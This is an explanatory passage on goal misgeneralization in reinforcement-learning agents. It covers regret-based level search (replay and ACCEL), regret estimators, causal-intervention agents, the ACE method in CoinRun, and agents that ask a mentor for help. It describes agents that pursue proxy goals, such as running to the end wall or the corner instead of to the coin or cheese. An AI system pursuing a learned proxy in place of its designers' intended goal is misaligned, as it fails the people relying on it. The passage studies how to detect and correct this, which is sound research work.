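P_S favours levels with high estimated regret. It is proportional to h(S)^(1/β), where S is the level's score and h converts scores into weights, for example by rank. P_C favours levels that the agent hasn't played for a while, because their regret estimates may be out of date.

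Suppose the buffer holds three levels and h is 1 divided by the level's rank. With β = 1, P_S assigns the levels probabilities of 55%, 27% and 18%, in rank order. With β = 0.5, the probabilities are 73%, 18% and 8%, so a smaller β concentrates training on the worst levels. The 2025 experiments used 0.1 for both β and ρ.

*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) introduced ACCEL, which adds a third kind of round. After the agent trains on levels from the buffer, the program makes altered copies of them, estimates the agent's regret in each copy, and keeps the copies with high estimates. In the 2025 version, each copy differs from the original by 12 random edits, such as adding a wall, removing one, or moving the mouse's starting place.

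If ACCEL reaches an equilibrium, where neither the agent nor the search can improve by changing what it does, the agent follows a minimax regret policy, but in practice training doesn't always reach an equilibrium.

### Two ways of estimating regret

Both methods need an estimate of regret to decide which levels to keep. The 2025 experiments compared two:

exact best return: regret ≈ best return found by a solver − agent's latest average return,

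best return so far: regret ≈ highest return ever achieved in the level − agent's latest average return.

The first needs a program that can solve the game, such as the shortest-path calculation for the mazes. The second works in any game, but only if the agent sometimes does well.

Suppose the best return in a maze is 0.59 and the mouse always runs to the corner. The first estimate gives a regret of 0.59. The second gives 0 if the mouse has never reached the cheese, the same value it would give if the cheese were unreachable. Once the mouse happens to reach the cheese by the shortest route, the second estimate rises to nearly 0.59, and the program will probably keep the level. This kind of search therefore works best when the agent still explores enough to find the true goal by accident.

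### Results in the three grid games

The 2025 paper tested both methods in Cheese in the Corner, Cheese on a Dish, and Keys and Chests. The search generally raised the share of distinguishing levels above the generator's, except in Keys and Chests with the "best return so far" estimate. The paper shows the increase only in graphs.

In Cheese in the Corner, every version of the search taught the agents to go to the cheese when 1% of the generator's levels were exceptions, whereas domain randomization needed about 10%. Some versions still worked at shares far below 1%. ACCEL with the exact best return was robust in all three games at every positive share tested, down to 0.001%. Replay with the "best return so far" estimate was the least robust overall.

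ACCEL generates one batch of new levels per training round on average, so by the earlier estimate it produces about 1.56 million new levels in a run, as many as domain randomization. If 0.001% of these are exceptions, there are about 16 in the whole run. Under domain randomization, the agent would play each exception in only one round, but ACCEL can keep an exception, train on it repeatedly, and fill the buffer with similar mazes.

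Even with 1,500 million training steps, domain randomization did worse in Cheese on a Dish than most of the search methods did with 200 million, at shares below 0.1%. The search takes extra time, because the agent also has to play levels it doesn't learn from. A search run took about 80 minutes in the two cheese games, compared with 40 minutes for domain randomization.

The extra grids marking the dish, a cue that was easy to detect, had misled agents trained with domain randomization but hardly affected those trained with a search. The share of exceptions that the search selected also stayed about the same.

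### When the regret estimate is wrong

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with the "best return so far" estimate did worse than domain randomization. The exceptions in this game are levels with ten keys and only three chests, so an agent is unlikely to open all the chests quickly by chance. The highest return so far is then too low an estimate of the best possible return, and the level appears to have little regret. The paper suggests that ACCEL's flexibility made matters worse, because bad estimates also determined which edited copies of levels it kept.

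Even the true regret can be small in this game. In the earlier example with seven spare keys, the script that collected every key first had a regret of only 0.13. An agent that gets lost in an ordinary level and misses one of several reachable chests could easily have higher regret. A search for high regret might then fill the buffer with levels that are hard to navigate and miss those that reveal the proxy.

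Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, argue that common regret estimates generally miss the most challenging levels. One estimate, positive value loss, is high when the agent does better than its critic expected, although agents should usually do worse than expected on a hard level. Another relies on at least one very good attempt, which is unlikely on a hard level. Their example is a maze in which a locked door sometimes blocks the only route to the goal. In most random mazes, the agent can ignore the door and the key, so random sampling rarely produces a level that requires both.

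Their alternative identifies attempts that ended worse than they had seemed likely to. At each step, it adds the rewards so far to the critic's estimate of the rewards still to come. The highest of these totals roughly estimates what a better policy could have earned, and the score is how far the attempt fell short of it. Mead and colleagues report that this works better than existing estimates. They also train a generator that builds each level piece by piece as the agent explores, and report that it outperforms replay in larger environments.

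The score that Mead and colleagues estimate might help to find a false cue in CoinRun. The critic that Langosco and colleagues examined predicted a reward at the end of the level even when there was no coin, so the score should rise when the agent waits at the wall and the episode ends without a reward. But Mead and colleagues set the score to zero in any level that the agent has never solved, to avoid selecting unsolvable ones. Their method would therefore discard levels where the agent always runs past the coin, and keep only those where it sometimes touches the coin by luck.

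### When no level breaks the rule

A search can find only exceptions that the generator or the edits can produce. In the standard CoinRun game, an agent that runs right and dodges obstacles perfectly has almost no regret in any level, so replay has no high-regret levels to find. Failing to find one is therefore evidence only about the levels that the search can reach.

ACCEL can go further if its edits can change the right thing. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* compared four versions, which in Cheese in the Corner differ in what happens to the cheese when the program copies a level:

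| Version | Position of the cheese in the copy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Unchanged | Better than "constant" |
| Binomial | Unchanged in about 35% of copies, otherwise usually drawn again from the original mixture | Between "identity" and "constant" |
| Constant | Always drawn again from the original mixture | Worse than "identity" |
| Unrestricted | A random free cell | Finds exceptions even when α = 0 |

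The main experiments used the identity version, which can multiply exceptions only after the generator has produced one. The constant version usually puts the cheese back in the corner, so it loses most of the exceptions it finds. When the original generator put the cheese in the corner of every level, only the unrestricted version could prevent misgeneralization.

A designer still has to write an edit that can move the cheese, but she doesn't have to suspect that the cheese's position matters. A general edit that moves any object to any free cell would cover position rules for every object. It would not cover rules about colours or the number of keys. To find unexpected regularities, she should therefore let the edits change as many properties of a level as the game allows, not only those she already suspects.

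The buffer's contents could also help with the audit. Suppose the cheese is outside the corner in 1% of ordinary levels but in 40% of the levels that the search keeps. Comparing the two feature tables would expose the false cue, even if the search had not yet corrected the agent. The comparison would only work for features in the tables, but a person could look through the worst levels and notice others.

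### Agents that test what causes what

A program can also change something within a level and check what happens, instead of searching for unusual levels. *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions* (Volodin, Wichers and Nixon, 2020) had an agent do this in a small grid world. The agent must eat food to stay alive, and it collects keys to open chests, which give a reward. A separate program learns a causal model from the agent's play. The model is a set of equations for how each feature of the game affects the others at the next timestep.

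In two of the three versions of the game, the agent usually picks up a key before it reaches the food, so the program tends to infer that having a key improves the agent's health. More recordings of the same behaviour would only reinforce this mistake. To correct it, the program needs recordings in which the agent opens a chest, which uses up the key, and then eats without one.

Volodin and colleagues gave the agent a new reward for behaviour that might disprove the current model. They tried three ways of setting this reward:

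- **Testing a link:** if the model claims that feature A raises feature B, the agent earns A − B, so it looks for situations where A is high and B is low.
- **Setting a feature:** the agent earns more the closer it brings one feature to a chosen value, such as no keys.
- **Seeking errors:** the agent earns more when the model's predictions are further from what happens.

The program then updates its model with the new recordings, and the cycle repeats.

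When the layout was random, even random play led to the correct model, because having a key was no longer correlated with eating. In the other two versions, random play and training on the game's own reward rarely or never led to it. Interventions led to the correct model more often, and seeking errors worked best on the fixed map. The other two interventions required picking the right link or feature to test, which became harder as the number of features grew.

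Volodin and colleagues measured whether the program learned the correct model, not whether the agent played better afterwards. They also wrote the code that computes the features, so the method needs a list of features but not of suspicious links between them. For generator artifacts, the method is limited mainly because the agent can only do what the game allows. In standard CoinRun, no action moves the coin away from the end wall, so an agent can't find out whether the coin or the wall brings the reward.

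A program with access to the game's memory has no such restriction. Dillies and colleagues, whose program wrongly inferred that the opponent in Pong moves at the ball's speed, found a second such mistake in Freeway. The program's equation for some of the cars included a number in memory that always equals −1 during play. The equation predicted the cars' movement correctly, but when the researchers changed that number, the cars' speed stayed the same.

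Dillies and colleagues made such changes by hand to check their results. They planned to have the program make the changes automatically but had not yet tested this. The same approach could move CoinRun's coin, because a program that can write to memory isn't limited to levels the generator produces.

### Rival readings of the reward

Because the training levels don't determine the goal, another approach is to generate several goals that fit them. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested one such method, the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE), in their paper *CoinRun*. They developed ACE themselves, and the algorithm is proprietary.

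The agent first trained in ordinary levels, with the coin at the end. It then explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins without receiving rewards, moving mainly right and recording the first 50 timesteps of each level. ACE compared these recordings with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and the other for getting the coin.

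Armstrong and colleagues then tried two ways of using the candidates. A "prudent" agent pursued the average of the two. For the other agent, a person looked at two images, one that scored highly under each candidate, and chose the image that showed the intended goal. This agent trained for another 100,000 timesteps in levels with moved coins, using the corresponding candidate as its reward. The table shows how often each agent got the coin in 50,000 different levels.

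| Agent | Coin collected |
|---|---|
| Random choice among moving right, jumping right and moving down-right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both candidates | 65.42% |
| ACE, candidate chosen by a person | 71.70% |

The paper calls the last result a more than four-fold improvement over the standard agent. This figure compares the agents' margins over the random right-moving agent, which are 16.2 percentage points for ACE and 3.6 for the standard agent. ACE's success rate was 12.6 points higher than the standard agent's, but it still missed the coin in 28% of levels. With 50,000 test levels, chance differences between levels can't explain the gain, but the paper gives only one figure per agent, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between training runs.

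An example from the paper supports the claim that the goal changed. The standard agent got stuck jumping against the end wall with the coin behind it. In the same situation, the ACE agent went back for the coin.

However, ACE needed levels with moved coins, though not their rewards. A designer who can generate such levels for CoinRun could train the agent on them with the correct reward instead. ACE would be more useful where unusual situations are easy to record but hard to score. It also can't help until someone has recorded a situation in which the cue and the goal are separate, because it needs such recordings to produce rival candidates that differ in a useful way.

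Two candidates may also be too few. In CoinRun, "move right", "reach the wall" and "get the coin" all fit the training levels. If neither candidate matches the true goal, a person choosing between them can only pick the better of two wrong goals.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar levels

An agent could also notice when a level is unusual and ask a supervisor what to do. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, using a CoinRun agent trained on levels with the coin at the end. The supervisor was a second agent trained on levels with randomly placed coins. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the supervisor chose the first agent's next action.

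The agent asked for help when it was less sure of its next action than it had usually been in training. Trinh and colleagues measured this uncertainty in five ways, one of which used the probability of the agent's most likely action. For each measure, they set the threshold for asking from values recorded in ordinary levels. A threshold at the 20th percentile, for example, made the agent ask for help in about 20% of timesteps. They ran each experiment in 1,000 levels.

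Help improved the results even when the agent rarely asked for it, and the five measures worked about equally well. But the agent mostly asked at the end wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it came across a coin in the middle of a level.

Trinh and colleagues then used an anomaly detector, a separate network trained to recognize ordinary observations. Its input was either the picture or the agent's internal representation of it. Both versions did better than the measures of uncertainty, though the picture version only barely. Neither clearly beat an agent that asked for help at random moments. Random requests probably worked well because some came early in the level, while the supervisor could still guide the agent to the coin.

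Trinh and colleagues tested whether better timing was possible by training two more networks, directly on levels with moved coins, to decide when to ask for help. Both did much better than every other method. The one given the image asked in 11.4% of timesteps when a coin was in view and never otherwise. The one given only the first agent's internal representation asked in 6.1% of timesteps with a coin in view and 13.4% without, and it tended to ask near ledges, where coins often lay.

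Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal representation doesn't include the coin. This would explain why the agent missed a misplaced coin, but the evidence is indirect. Ledges may have been easier for the second network to use, even if the representation contained some information about the coin. Training a simple classifier to detect the coin from the same representation would be a more direct test. Langosco and colleagues' agent also missed fewer coins than it would have if it had ignored them completely, so that network may contain some information about the coin.

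An agent can't use its own uncertainty to detect changes in a feature it has learned to ignore. If the coin is missing from the agent's representation, this is a serious problem for finding unexpected cues. A detector that works on the image itself avoids the problem, but the coin is small, and changes in the scenery may affect many more pixels than a change in the coin.

Requests for help could still reveal a false cue to the designer. If an agent repeatedly asks for help at an end wall with no coin beside it, she can see that it has learned to associate the wall with the coin. The requests come too late to prevent the mistake in that level, but they could lead her to change the generator.

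### Could language models find the regularities?

A language model could read a generator's code or a sample of its levels, list features that might predict the reward, and write levels that break each regularity. Dillies and colleagues make a similar suggestion, that a language model could choose the more plausible of two rules that fit the same recordings, but they report no test of this. They did use GPT-4o to label the numbers that their program found in a game's memory, and it correctly identified one as the ball's vertical speed.

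Researchers already use language models to generate training environments. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) cites examples such as Eurekaverse, which generates a series of environments for an agent to learn from. As of October 2026, no published work seems to have tested whether language models can find unsuspected generator artifacts or write levels that expose them, although such a test may have gone unnoticed. Yang and colleagues studied false cues in a language model's training questions, but they planted those cues themselves.

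A good way to test whether a language model can find unsuspected regularities would be to add hidden ones to some generators, leave others unchanged, and count how many the model finds and how many false alarms it raises. Researchers would have to invent new regularities, because the model's training data probably includes the fact that CoinRun's coin is always at the end.
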